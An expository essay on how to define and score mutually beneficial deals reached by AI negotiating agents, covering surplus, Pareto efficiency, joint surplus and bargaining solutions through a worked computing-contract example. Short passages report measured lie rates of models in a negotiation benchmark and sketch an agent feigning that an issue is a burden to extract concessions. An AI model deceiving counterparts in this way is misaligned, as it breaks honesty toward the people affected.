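# Defining and measuring mutually beneficial deals in AI bargaining

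## The parts of a bargaining problem

In bargaining, two or more parties with partly conflicting interests look for terms that each prefers to no agreement. People bargain for themselves or through a lawyer, a broker or a union official, and they have begun to use AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents running on the company's Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, with no human intervention once trading had started. The Business Times column *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?* describes how Muse, Meta's personal agent, offered to phone an internet provider's retention team and ask for a lower bill. The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect agents that search, negotiate and transact for people to dramatically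 reduce the cost of doing business in digital markets.

Judging whether a deal was good for both sides is harder than counting closed deals, partly because the answer depends on facts about the two sides that an outsider rarely has, and partly because people mean different things by "good for both". Economists and negotiation researchers share most of the vocabulary needed to separate these issues.

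### Parties, issues and deals

A *party* is anyone whose consent the deal needs. When an agent bargains, the person or organisation it bargains for is its *principal*, and a deal is judged by how well it serves the principals. The distinction between agent and principal matters more for AI agents than for a person haggling over her own car, because an agent can bargain skilfully for something its principal doesn't want. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a follow-up experiment in which agents traded books on behalf of employees, the agents traded well, but the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about what their principals wanted.

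The principals may also have prepared their agents without contacting each other. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) take as their standard case two companies that separately train systems to negotiate for them, then deploy them without agreeing on how the systems should deal with each other.

An *issue* is a question the parties have to settle, such as price or delivery date. A *deal*, or package, is a set of agreed terms with one choice for every issue. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which language models negotiate business-school cases against each other and against students. It includes a job offer with salary and bonus on a continuous scale and a fixed menu of options for start date, location, job assignment and benefits. The candidate needs to value the whole package rather than each term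 separately, because a low salary may be acceptable with the right location and unacceptable without it.

### Utility, walking away and surplus

*Utility* is a number expressing how much a party values an outcome. The party prefers outcomes with higher numbers, but the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. If u describes a party's preferences, then so does αu + β, for any β and any positive α. Bargaining theory normally uses this kind of utility, which also describes choices between gambles. If only the ranking of outcomes without risk mattered, any change to the numbers that kept their order would be allowed. We therefore can't tell which of two parties is doing better by comparing a utility of 120 for one with a utility of 90 for the other.

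A party's *walk-away value* is what it gets if there is no deal. Negotiation researchers call it the BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement), and bargaining theorists call it the disagreement point. Zhu and colleagues define it as the value of the party's best outside option, so for a candidate with three other job offers, it is the value of the best of the three.

A party's *surplus* from a deal is its utility from the deal minus its walk-away value, or s = u − b. Suppose a buyer values a contract at 120 and its next-best supplier at 100, so its surplus is 20. If we move the zero of the scale so that these values become 520 and 500, the surplus is still 20, because the shift β appears in both terms and cancels. If we instead halve the unit, the values become 240 and 200 and the surplus becomes 40, although the buyer's situation hasn't changed. Because surplus depends on this arbitrary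 unit, adding one party's surplus to another's makes sense only if both scales use the same unit, such as money.

Surplus also depends on things outside the contract. If a rival supplier cuts its price, the buyer's surplus from a draft contract falls even though the draft hasn't changed. This is a problem for anyone who wants to judge a deal from its text alone.

The *zone of possible agreement* is the set of deals that leave no party below its walk-away value. Zhu and colleagues use a stricter version in which every party must end up above that value, because a party with nothing to gain may sensibly leave anyway due to risk, effort or reputation. The two versions differ only on deals that leave some party exactly at its walk-away value, one of which appears below.

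The zone can be empty. Sometimes every possible deal contains a deal-breaker, a term that at least one party will not accept in any circumstances. Zhu and colleagues give such outcomes a utility of minus infinity. In other cases, nobody rules out every deal, but each acceptable one leaves at least one party no better off than walking away. Either way, the right result is no deal, and a measure that credits every agreement would reward models that sign anyway. Zhu and colleagues tested candidate models on a site purchase with an empty zone and kept only those that reliably walked away.

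*Private information* is what one party knows about its own values, costs or alternatives and the other does not. In the PieArena cases, each side sees its own scoring rule and walk-away value but not its counterpart's. This is also normal in business. Neither side can then see the zone of possible agreement, so each has to guess it from the other's offers and arguments. Each also has some reason to make its own position look worse than it is.

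### One price or several issues

The simplest bargaining problem has a single issue, the price. In Project Deal, the same seller sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 in one run of the market and for $38 in another, where a weaker model represented the seller. Suppose, with invented figures, that the bike was worth $30 to the seller and $80 to the buyer. At $38 the seller gains $8 and the buyer gains $42, while at $65 the seller gains $35 and the buyer gains $15. The total is $50 both times. If the bike is worth v to the buyer and c to the seller, and the price is p, the buyer's surplus is v − p and the seller's is p − c. Their sum is v − c, which does not depend on the price.

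Zhu and colleagues call such cases constant-sum, or more loosely zero-sum. "Zero-sum" can mislead, because one side's gain is the other's loss only when we compare one deal with another. If the talks fail, the buyer and seller lose the whole $50, so they share an interest in reaching a sale even while they disagree about the price.

When a negotiation covers several issues, the total value to the parties can depend on the terms. This happens when the parties care about the issues to different degrees, or when they want the same thing on one of them. For example, salary may matter most to a candidate and start date to the employer. Each can then concede on the issue it cares about less, and both can end up better off than if they had split every issue evenly. But if both sides cared about the issues in the same proportions and wanted the opposite on all of them, the total would be fixed, as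 it is when two people haggle over a price.

### A computing contract

For example, suppose agent A negotiates for a buyer of computing capacity and agent B for the supplier. They are considering a basic contract and three possible changes to it: fast delivery, a long term, and moving the work to the supplier's northern site. The basic contract gives each agent's principal a surplus of 20, which we write as (20, 20), with the surplus for A's principal always first. The figures are easiest to read as thousands of dollars for both firms.

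Fast delivery adds 60 for A, whose principal has a product to launch, and subtracts 20 for B, whose principal must pay for overtime and rushed shipping. A long term subtracts 10 for A, whose principal loses flexibility, and adds 50 for B, whose principal can borrow against the guaranteed revenue. The northern site adds 10 for each, because it is closer to the buyer's users and power is cheaper there for the supplier. We assume that each change has the same effect whatever else is in the contract, although in a real contract a long term might make slow delivery easier to bear. The three yes-or-no choices give eight packages, and this assumption lets us find the value of each by addition.

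| Package | A's surplus | B's surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Basic contract | 20 | 20 |
| Fast delivery | 80 | 0 |
| Long term | 10 | 70 |
| Northern site | 30 | 30 |
| Fast delivery and long term | 70 | 50 |
| Fast delivery and northern site | 90 | 10 |
| Long term and northern site | 20 | 80 |
| All three | 80 | 60 |

Walking away gives (0, 0), so all eight packages lie in the zone of possible agreement. Fast delivery alone is on the boundary because it gives B exactly 0, and the strict definition used by Zhu and colleagues would exclude it.

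Suppose the agents start from the basic contract and consider the changes one at a time. B should refuse A's request for fast delivery, which would cut B's surplus from 20 to 0. A should refuse B's request for a long term, which would cut A's surplus from 20 to 10. Both firms then stay at 20. If the agents combine the two requests, they reach (70, 50), because A gives up 10 to gain 60 and B gives up 20 to gain 50. This is a *trade across issues*, in which each side gives way on what it cares about less. Researchers call it logrolling, a word borrowed from legislators who swap votes.

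The northern site is a *compatible issue*, one on which both sides want the same thing, so neither needs to trade anything for it. They may well not notice this. A knows that the northern site is worth 10 to its own principal, but it may assume that the supplier would resent the move. It might then keep quiet about the site, or offer to drop the request in return for something else. An agreement on fast delivery and a long term without the northern site would look like a success to both sides, but each firm would get 10 less than it could have.

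Unlike the reader of the table, A sees only the first column of figures and B only the second. A would most like fast delivery and the northern site, which gives A 90 and B 10. B would most like a long term and the northern site, which gives B 80 and A 20. If each opens with its favourite, the two will appear to be in conflict over delivery and length, and their offers will not show that another package gives A 80 and B 60. Even finding that package does not end the conflict, since each agent can still hope to talk the other into something closer to its own favourite.

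### A good outcome, a fair division and cooperative conduct

People use "cooperative" for at least three properties of a negotiation, any of which can occur without the others.

An outcome is good if the parties found terms that served them well, given what was possible. The northern site alone gives the firms 30 each, which is better for both than the basic contract, but it is still a poor outcome because all three changes together would give them 80 and 60. We can judge an outcome from the parties' utilities and the list of available deals, without knowing what the agents said. Researchers usually score it either by Pareto efficiency (no other deal is better for one party and at least as good for the rest) or by joint surplus, the sum of the parties' surpluses.

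Fairness is a separate criterion from efficiency. The two firms gain equally at (30, 30), but both would gain more at (80, 60), where A gets more than B. Someone who cares only about equality would have to prefer (30, 30), even though it is worse for both firms. Efficiency also cannot settle whether (90, 10) or (20, 80) is preferable, because any change from (90, 10) that helps B hurts A, and any change from (20, 80) that helps A hurts B. Choosing between them requires a rule for dividing gains. The best-known rule is the solution John Nash proposed in 1950, but not all rules pick the same deal.

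Stastny and colleagues define a bargaining problem as a game with several Pareto-efficient equilibria over which the principals' preferences conflict. (In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone.) If the principals are indifferent between the efficient equilibria, the players have only a coordination problem, like two drivers choosing which side of the road to use. Some splits are hard to defend under any impartial standard. In a game where the players can get either (15, 10) or (1, 11), Stastny and colleagues call (1, 11) unreasonable because it has a smaller total, more inequality and a lower payoff for the worse-off player. Often, though, reasonable standards favor different deals. Two companies might each train an agent on a defensible idea of fairness, and the agents might still fail to agree on any deal, even though each company would consider its own agent cooperative.

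The third property, cooperative conduct, concerns whether the agents told the truth, kept their word, looked for terms that would help the other side and refrained from exploiting its mistakes. The evidence for it is mostly in the transcript. In the computing contract, B could pretend that the northern site is a burden, "concede" it, and demand a long contract term in return. If A then secures fast delivery as well, the result is (80, 60), an excellent outcome reached partly by deceit. Two honest agents with a short deadline could settle on the northern site alone and run out of time to discuss delivery.

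The experiments so far give some reason to think that, in practice too, agents can behave very differently and still get similar results. Zhu and colleagues used other language models as judges to score lying separately from payoffs. Grok 4 had a lie rate of about 11% and Gemini 3 Pro about 40%, though both negotiated competitively. In Project Swap, according to Realtid's Swedish news report *AI ska förhandla din lön*, Anthropic had agents trade books for 201 employees. It told half of the agents to be ruthless and the other half to also make sure everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while moving from Anthropic's cheapest model to a stronger one brought a gain six times as large. With a gap that small, it would be hard to tell from the results alone which agents had been told to be ruthless. The instruction did sometimes change who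 got what. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* reports that the more cooperative agents at times accepted a less preferred book so that every participant would get one. It is fair to ask whether those agents served their own principals well, but that is a separate question from whether they behaved decently.

### Where the ideas came from

Outcomes are the part of a bargaining problem that has been studied longest. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the Irish economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth considered two people exchanging goods. He called the set of settlements that the two cannot change without making one of them worse off the contract curve. He also saw that, without competition from other traders, the two would end up somewhere on the curve, but theory could not determine where.

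Nash addressed that gap in "The Bargaining Problem" (1950). He listed conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet and proved that only one point satisfies them all. His paper described a negotiation using only the set of utilities the parties could reach and the utilities they would have without a deal. Most later theory has kept that form, which leaves out everything the parties say to each other.

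Richard Walton and Robert McKersie put much of that back in *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations* (1965), a study of unions and employers. They distinguished distributive bargaining, in which the sides divide something fixed, from integrative bargaining, in which they solve a shared problem. They also treated the relationship between the sides and the bargaining within each side as separate processes. Their attention to bargaining within each side anticipated the worry about whether an agent has understood its principal. Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Harvard, combined the mathematical and behavioural work in *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982). He had negotiators score packages, ran classroom exercises with confidential instructions for each side, and compared the deals people struck with the best ones available. The cases in PieArena, which Zhu and colleagues adapted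 from MBA negotiation courses, belong to the same tradition.

Computer scientists were building automated negotiators well before language models, but around 2020 some AI researchers began to treat cooperation as a research problem in its own right. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, set out an agenda covering cooperation among machines, among people, and between the two. A year later, Stastny and colleagues, including Dafoe, pointed out that most multi-agent learning research had studied games with a single obvious cooperative outcome, so the question of whose idea of fairness should prevail hardly came up. That question has since become a practical one for companies. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported, according to NDTV Profit, that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers represent a client while still honouring a fair outcome, as part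 of its work on what it calls "negotiating norms" for AI agents.

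## Pareto efficiency and joint surplus as scores

Pareto efficiency is a pass-or-fail test and joint surplus is a total. Researchers on automated negotiation often report a version of each. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) lists both distance from the Pareto frontier and joint utility as measures of success, and *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), a study of language models bargaining as buyer and seller, also uses both. The two scores measure different things and can rank a pair of deals in opposite orders.

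### Dominance and the frontier

One deal *weakly dominates* another if it is at least as good for every party and better for at least one. It *strictly dominates* the other if it is better for every party. A deal is Pareto-efficient if no feasible deal weakly dominates it, and the Pareto frontier is the set of all Pareto-efficient deals.

In the computing contract, the northern site adds 10 for each firm, so adding it to any package strictly improves on the original for both. The frontier therefore excludes the four packages without it: the basic contract, fast delivery, a long term, and fast delivery with a long term. Of the four that remain, the package with all three changes (80, 60) strictly dominates the northern site alone (30, 30). That leaves three packages on the frontier: fast delivery with the northern site (90, 10), all three changes (80, 60), and a long term with the northern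 site (20, 80). Moving from any of these to another helps one firm and hurts the other.

The difference between weak and strict dominance matters when one party is indifferent. Suppose the northern site made no difference to the buyer but still saved the supplier 10. Fast delivery and a long term would then give (70, 50) without the site and (70, 60) with it. The second package only weakly dominates the first, so the first is inefficient by the usual definition but would pass a laxer test that fails a deal only when every party could do better. The laxer test has some merit, since the buyer has no reason of its own to agree to the change. Most researchers still use weak dominance, because leaving out the site loses the supplier 10 without benefiting anyone.

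### The efficiency score

A deal's efficiency score is its joint surplus, s_A + s_B, divided by the largest joint surplus available. Zhu and colleagues call the joint surplus the "total pie" and report this ratio for PieArena, their negotiation benchmark. In the computing contract, the largest joint surplus is 140, which comes from making all three changes. The last two columns of the table show distance and a count of better packages, which are discussed below.

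| Package | Surplus (A, B) | Pareto-efficient | Efficiency score | Distance to nearest efficient package | Packages that dominate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic contract | (20, 20) | No | 29% | 60.0 | 4 |
| Fast delivery | (80, 0) | No | 57% | 14.1 | 2 |
| Long term | (10, 70) | No | 57% | 14.1 | 1 |
| Northern site | (30, 30) | No | 43% | 51.0 | 2 |
| Fast delivery and long term | (70, 50) | No | 86% | 14.1 | 1 |
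| Fast delivery and northern site | (90, 10) | Yes | 71% | 0 | 0 |
| Long term and northern site | (20, 80) | Yes | 71% | 0 | 0 |
| All three | (80, 60) | Yes | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The package with the largest joint surplus is always Pareto-efficient, because any deal that dominated it would have a larger surplus. But an efficient package can have a smaller joint surplus than an inefficient one. Fast delivery with the northern site is efficient and scores 100/140, or 71%, while fast delivery with a long term is inefficient and scores 120/140, or 86%.

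The two packages fall short in different ways. At (70, 50) the firms have overlooked the northern site, and a mediator could easily fix the deal by pointing it out, since neither firm would object. At (90, 10) the firms have created 40 less than they could have, but both packages with a higher total would leave A's principal worse off, by 10 or 20, so A has good reason to refuse them. The Pareto test is therefore useful for checking whether the agents overlooked something, and the efficiency score for measuring how much value the two firms realised.

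Neither Pareto efficiency nor the efficiency score helps much when the parties bargain only over price. The folding bike in Anthropic's market sold for $38 in one run and $65 in another. On the invented valuations used earlier, both sales were Pareto-efficient and had an efficiency score of 100%, and any other price between the two walk-away values would have scored the same. The efficiency score also ignores how the gains are split when a deal covers several issues, so a package worth 140 to one party and 0 to the other would score the same as one worth 70 to each.

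An efficiency percentage can look more impressive than it is because even random choices can score well. The eight packages have an average joint surplus of 90, so two agents who picked a package at random would average 64%, which makes 71% a weak result. This baseline differs from one case to the next, so efficiency scores from different negotiations aren't directly comparable unless someone reports the baselines. Zhu and colleagues had 23 pairs of MBA students negotiate a job offer, and the pairs averaged 87%. How good that result is depends partly on what a pair choosing at random from the same menu would have averaged.

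Evaluators also need to decide whether to include failed talks, which give (0, 0) and an efficiency score of zero, in an agent's average. If half of an agent's negotiations end at the best package and the other half end without a deal, its average efficiency is 100% over signed deals and 50% over all talks. Negotiation researchers tend to report deal quality and impasse rates separately. Tripp and Sondak (1992), in *An evaluation of dependent variables in experimental negotiation studies*, examined impasse rates alongside Pareto efficiency, and Warsitzka, Zhang and colleagues, in *Expanding the pie or spoiling the cake?*, used both joint gains and impasse rates to study how the number of issues affects the quality of outcomes. Where the zone of possible agreement is empty, the efficiency score has no sensible value, because the best the parties can do is walk away with a joint surplus of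 zero.

Both scores also need a check that the deal lies inside the zone. Suppose a ninth package gave A 160 and B −15. It would be Pareto-efficient, since no other package gives A as much, and its joint surplus of 145 would be the highest, but B should never sign it. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), a study in which language models negotiate as customer and supplier, found that the models accepted terms that left them worse off 15.1% of the time.

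### Grading the deals below the frontier

The basic contract and the package of fast delivery with a long contract term both fail the Pareto test, even though the package is far better for both firms. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to measure how far a deal falls short of Pareto efficiency.

A common fix is to measure the deal's distance from the frontier. If the deal gives (a, b), the score is the smallest value of √((a − a′)² + (b − b′)²) over all efficient deals (a′, b′). *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* uses the distance to the nearest efficient contract. *From Overload to Convergence* (2026), a study of people negotiating with an AI over several issues, uses Euclidean distance to the frontier and interprets it as the value the negotiators failed to capture.

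The distance to the frontier doesn't measure what the parties could have gained together, because the nearest point on the frontier may be one that they wouldn't both agree to move to. For example, the northern site alone is at (30, 30). The nearest efficient package, a long term with the northern site, is 51 away at (20, 80), and A's principal would lose 10 by moving there. The package with all three changes, which both firms would prefer, is 58 away.

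Lopsided deals also score well on distance to the frontier. Fast delivery alone leaves the supplier with nothing, yet it is 14.1 from the frontier, the same as fast delivery with a long term. The ends of the frontier are lopsided too, so a deal that gives almost everything to one side lies near one of them.

Another fix is to count the deals that dominate the one reached. This uses only each party's own ranking, so it doesn't depend on the units of utility. Four packages dominate the basic contract and only one dominates fast delivery with a long term, so the second deal scores better, as it should. But lopsided deals again score well. Only one package dominates a long term alone, at (10, 70), because few packages give the supplier as much as 70.

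A refinement also counts the packages that the agreement dominates. The score is 1 − D/(D + I), where D is the number of packages that dominate the agreement and I is the number it dominates. Fast delivery with a long term dominates two packages, the basic contract and the northern site alone, and is dominated by one, so it scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Fast delivery alone and a long term alone each dominate nothing, so they score 0. This seems to me to rank the dominated packages more sensibly, but (90, 10) still gets a perfect score, as does the rest of the frontier.

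Any count depends on how the analyst lists the options. If the supplier had two equally good northern buildings and the analyst listed them separately, two packages instead of one would dominate fast delivery with a long term, even though the firms' situation would be the same.

Clyman (1995), in *Measures of Joint Performance in Dyadic Mixed-Motive Negotiations*, argued that this kind of trouble is unavoidable. Every possible measure of two negotiators' joint performance makes a particular division of the gains ideal in some settings, and there it rewards negotiators for acting against their own interests. Clyman concluded that no measure can apply to every negotiation. Joint surplus has this problem in the computing contract. If A's developers graded it on the efficiency score, A would score better by giving up (90, 10) for (80, 60), which would leave the firm it represents 10 worse off.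 The
 view that A ought to do so because the supplier gains so much is a judgment about how to divide gains, not a neutral finding about performance.

### Which deals count as feasible

A deal is efficient only relative to a list of alternatives. If the supplier had never mentioned a northern site, fast delivery with a long term would have been efficient. Adding options can make an efficient deal inefficient, but never the reverse.

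*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* shows how much the choice of list can matter, because it draws more than one frontier for the same negotiation. One covers contracts with fixed terms. Another also allows contingent contracts, whose terms depend on what happens later. A third consists of the contracts that a simple concession-making program reaches, so it shows what a known procedure can attain rather than everything that is possible. A fixed contract can be efficient among fixed contracts and still be worse than a contingent one. Whether the negotiators did badly in that case depends on whether they could have been expected to think of the contingency.

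Comparing every pair is impractical with thousands of possible contracts, so the study traces the frontier by setting a minimum utility for each party and varying it. The same method can be applied by hand to the computing contract. If the supplier must get at least 0, the buyer can get at most 90. The buyer's maximum falls to 80 once the supplier's minimum rises above 10, and to 20 once it rises above 60. This gives the same three packages as before.

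### Adding utilities that lack a common unit

Pareto efficiency needs only each party's own ranking of the deals, while joint surplus also needs a common unit.

Suppose the figures in the computing contract were scores on each firm's private scale instead of dollars. B's analyst could then multiply all of B's scores by 4 without changing the supplier's preferences, even among gambles. The same deals would still be Pareto efficient, but the sums would change, and a different deal would have the highest total.

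| Package | Joint surplus | Joint surplus with B's figures × 4 | Sum with each firm scaled from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast delivery and long term | 120 | 270 | 1.40 |
| Fast delivery and northern site | 100 | 130 | 1.13 |
| Long term and northern site | 100 | 340 | 1.22 |
| All three | 140 | 320 | 1.64 |

Before the rescaling, all three changes together had the largest total. After it, they total 320, while a long term with the northern site totals 340. An analyst who relied on the rescaled totals would advise A's principal to accept 20 instead of 80 because of a change in notation.

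Distance to the frontier has the same weakness. The rescaling changes which efficient package is nearest to the northern site alone, from the supplier's favourite to the buyer's.

It helps to check how much the relative size of the units could change before a different deal had the highest total. If k is the factor applied to B's figures, making all three changes gives a total of 80 + 60k, and a long term with the northern site gives 20 + 80k, which is larger only when k is above 3. By the same arithmetic, fast delivery with the northern site has the highest total only when k is below 0.2. So making all three changes is best as long as a unit of B's utility is worth between 0.2 and 3 units of A's. An analyst who can't fix the unit exactly may still be confident that it lies in that range. This check takes little work and would make many published welfare figures easier to interpret.

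### Paying in money

The usual reply is to measure everything in money. If both columns are in thousands of dollars, multiplying only one of them by 4 would put them in different units, so they could no longer be added together.

Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, take this approach in AgenticPay, a set of simulated markets for AI buyers and sellers. The buyer's utility is the value of the product to it, minus the price, plus or minus a dollar amount for each other term. The seller's utility is the price, minus its costs, plus or minus its own dollar amounts. The price cancels from the sum, as it did with the folding bike, but the other terms can change the total. Choosing the option with the highest combined value for each term separately maximizes the total. In the computing contract, fast delivery adds 60 − 20 = 40 to the total, a long term adds 50 − 10 = 40, and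 the northern site adds 20. All three amounts are positive, so the best package includes all three options.

If the firms can also pay each other, more deals become feasible and the disagreement between the two scores nearly disappears. Fast delivery with the northern site gives the buyer 90 and the supplier 10. The supplier could offer the buyer 20 to accept a long term as well, which would give the buyer 80 + 20 = 100 and the supplier 60 − 20 = 40, so both would be better off. Similarly, the buyer could start from (20, 80), ask for fast delivery and pay the supplier 30, which would bring them to (50, 90). With such payments, only the package with the largest joint surplus is efficient, and it is efficient with any payment that leaves both firms willing to sign. Liu and colleagues note that in their two-party tasks, a deal is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximizes joint surplus.

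Side payments also partly answer Clyman's objection. An agent that represents the buyer no longer has to sacrifice its principal's interests to raise the total, because the supplier can pay the buyer for the concession. The agents still have to agree on the amount, which doesn't affect the efficiency score.

This works under conditions that don't always hold. Someone must have the cash and the authority to pay it. A purchasing agent may have a fixed budget, and some payments are illegal, as when a supplier pays a public official to accept a longer contract. A dollar must also be worth the same to a party no matter how many it already has. That is roughly true of a large company signing a small contract, but not of a start-up that can't meet next month's payroll, for which the first $20,000 matters more than the next $20,000.

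### Compensation that nobody pays

Economists have tried to judge changes by their total gains without requiring the winners to compensate the losers. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor proposed counting a change as an improvement if those who gain from it could compensate those who lose and still be better off, whether or not they do. John Hicks proposed a close variant the same year, and the idea became known as the Kaldor-Hicks test. It was partly an answer to Lionel Robbins, who had argued in 1932 that no observation could establish whether one person's satisfaction was greater than another's. Kaldor hoped that economists could recommend policies without making such comparisons.

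Moving from a long term with the northern site to all three changes passes the test. The buyer gains 60 and the supplier loses 20, so the buyer could hand over 40 and keep 20. If the buyer pays, the result is an ordinary Pareto improvement. Otherwise, the supplier is 20 worse off, and the buyer's ability to cover that loss gives the supplier no reason to agree.

The compensation test doesn't avoid the problem of units either. When compensation is in money and a dollar is worth the same to a party however much money that party has, a move passes exactly when joint surplus rises, so the test gives the same ranking as joint surplus. When no money can change hands, compensation would have to come from choosing a different package, and the test becomes equivalent to Pareto dominance. Outside the first case, the test can also give contradictory results. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a change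 and its reversal can both pass, because the change alters how much each side can afford to pay.

Hicks had a better argument for leaving the compensation unpaid. If people follow the rule over many decisions, he wrote in 1941, the gains and losses will probably fall on different people at different times, and almost everyone will end up better off. This argument could apply to two firms whose agents make hundreds of small deals with each other, but it is weak for a single large contract or when the same side always makes the concession.

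### Scaling each party from 0 to 1

Another reply is to put both parties on the same scale by giving each a 0 for walking away and a 1 for the best package it could hope for, then adding the two scores. The economists Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens defended a version of this in 1999 under the name relative utilitarianism. The buyer's best is 90 and the supplier's is 80, so all three changes score 80/90 + 60/80 = 1.64. Multiplying the supplier's figures by 4 turns 60/80 into 240/320, which leaves the score unchanged.

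The drawback is that the scale now depends on the extremes. Suppose the supplier could also offer a package worth 300 to the buyer and 0 to itself. The buyer's scale then runs to 300. The score for the package with all three changes falls to 0.27 + 0.75 = 1.02, while the score for a long term with the northern site falls only to 0.07 + 1 = 1.07, which is now the highest. The new offer comes last of the three at 1.00, but adding it reverses the order of the other two. In dollars, it would create 300, more than twice as much as any other package. If the firms could pay each other, the buyer could accept it, pay the supplier 100, and leave both better off than under the highest-scoring package.

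Scaling each party's utility from 0 to 1 treats the parties as if they had equal amounts at stake. This can be reasonable, for instance when two flatmates divide chores, but sometimes the difference in stakes is the most important fact about the negotiation, and the scaling hides it. Researchers who report "normalised" utilities have not necessarily scaled them this way. Liu and colleagues, for example, divide both parties' figures by the same number, the maximum joint surplus, and so keep the dollar as the common unit.

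Balakrishnan, Patton and Wilken favour a different technique for buyer–seller negotiations, data envelopment analysis, which operations researchers use to compare branches or hospitals that produce several outputs. In its basic form, the analyst gives each deal the weights on the two parties that make it look best, then divides its weighted total by the highest total any deal reaches under those weights, so no one has to choose a common unit. Fast delivery with a long term looks best when the buyer's surplus counts five times as much as the supplier's, and it scores 400/460, or 87%. Fast delivery alone looks best when only the buyer's surplus counts, and it scores 80/90, or 89%. The second deal scores slightly higher even though it gives the supplier nothing, which is hard to accept in a measure of how well both sides did.

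### Harsanyi's case for comparing utilities

John Harsanyi thought that economists should stop avoiding comparing people's utilities. In a 1955 paper, he assumed that each person ranks gambles consistently, that an impartial evaluator does too, and that the evaluator is indifferent between two options whenever everyone affected is. He proved that the evaluator must then rank options by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. This result supports adding utilities without assuming from the start that they should be added.

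However, the theorem doesn't determine the weights. If B's analyst multiplies the supplier's figures by 4, an evaluator can divide the supplier's weight by 4 and get the same ranking, but the evaluator still needs some basis for the original weight.

To compare one person's gains with another's, Harsanyi relied on imagination and evidence. People constantly judge that a delay would bother one friend more than another by imagining themselves in each friend's position, with that friend's tastes. He believed that the same psychological laws govern everyone and that differences in taste come from differences in biology and experience, so such judgements can be more or less accurate. Robbins would reply that two careful observers may still disagree, with no experiment to settle it. Harsanyi seems right that rough comparisons are often possible, and they may be enough. An evaluator could recommend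 all three changes in the computing contract knowing only that the supplier's unit is between a fifth and three times the buyer's.

His method suits people better than companies, because a company doesn't experience a late delivery and so there is nothing to imagine. One could try to compare the effects on its owners, staff and customers, but money is the more practical unit for most commercial contracts.

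### Where money is a poor unit

Dollars are a poor measure of joint surplus when one party has much less money than the other. Suppose a tenant would pay at most $60 a month to have her heating repaired, because she can spare no more, and the landlord would need $100 a month to cover the work. In dollars, the repair lowers the joint surplus by $40. If a richer tenant would pay $300 a month for the same repair, it would raise the joint surplus by $200, even though the two tenants may suffer equally from the cold. What people would pay depends on their means as well as their needs, so an agent trained to maximise joint surplus in dollars would tend to favour the terms that richer people want.

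Weighting each party's dollars can correct for this. The figure used in the 2022 edition of the Green Book, the British Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, implies that an extra pound is worth about two and a half times as much to someone with half the income. If the tenant has half the landlord's income, her $60 counts as roughly $150 and the repair becomes worthwhile. Choosing a weight requires the kind of comparison of utilities that Robbins distrusted, but leaving the dollars unweighted also compares utilities, with a weight of one.

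Other terms have no price. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* measures how strongly Israelis and Palestinians favour or oppose eight components of a peace agreement, each compared with the status quo. Israelis most wanted Palestinian recognition of Israel as the nation-state of the Jewish people, and Palestinians most wanted a freeze on all settlement building. Adding an Israeli score to a Palestinian one would assume an exchange rate that nobody has established, even if both were plotted on a single axis. Pareto dominance doesn't require one. Palestinians valued unrestricted access to holy sites and Israelis did not see it as a loss, so on these figures that component would be a Pareto improvement on the status quo whatever the units.

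A side payment can make a deal worse for people who regard the issue at stake as sacred. Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues reported in 2007 that Israeli settlers and Palestinians who held an issue sacred reacted with more anger to a proposed compromise over it when the proposal also included material compensation.

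## Rules for dividing the gains

Three packages for the computing contract are Pareto efficient, and one of them has the largest joint surplus, but neither criterion settles how much each firm should get. A *bargaining solution* is a rule that picks one deal from the feasible set, given the walk-away values. The best known are the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions. Each is based on a defensible idea of fairness, and each picks a different deal for the computing contract.

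The rules are easiest to apply if the firms can also agree on a lottery between packages. The packages that matter most here are all three changes (80, 60) and a long term with the northern site (20, 80). They differ only in fast delivery, so a lottery between them guarantees the other two changes and leaves fast delivery to chance. If the probability of fast delivery is q, the buyer's expected gain is 20 + 60q and the supplier's is 80 − 20q. In practice, the supplier might instead rush a fraction q of the shipments.

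### Three bargaining solutions

The *Nash solution* is the deal with the largest product of surpluses, s_A × s_B. Some researchers also use this product as a score in experiments. All three changes give 80 × 60 = 4,800, compared with 1,600 for the supplier's favourite package and 900 for the buyer's. No lottery gives a larger product. If q is lowered until the supplier gains 1, the buyer loses 3, and the product falls because 3 is a larger share of 80 than 1 is of 60. Moving towards the buyer's favourite is even worse, because the supplier loses 5 for each 1 that the buyer gains.

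Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed an alternative in 1975. Let m_A and m_B be each party's best case, the most it could get without pushing the other below its walk-away value. The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* is the efficient deal at which s_A/m_A = s_B/m_B, so each party gets the same fraction of its best case. The buyer's best case is 90 and the supplier's is 80. With fast delivery 85% likely, each firm gets about 79% of its best case.

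The *egalitarian solution*, proposed by Kalai in 1977, maximises the smaller of the two surpluses. Here it gives the firms equal gains, which they reach when fast delivery is 75% likely.

| Rule | Chance of fast delivery | Surplus (A, B) | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 100% | (80, 60) | 140 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 85% | (70.9, 63.0) | 133.9 |
| Egalitarian | 75% | (65, 65) | 130 |

Fast delivery is worth 40 to the two firms together, and without payments they can shift value to the supplier only by giving up fast delivery some of the time. The supplier gets 5 more under the egalitarian solution than under the Nash solution, and the buyer gets 15 less.

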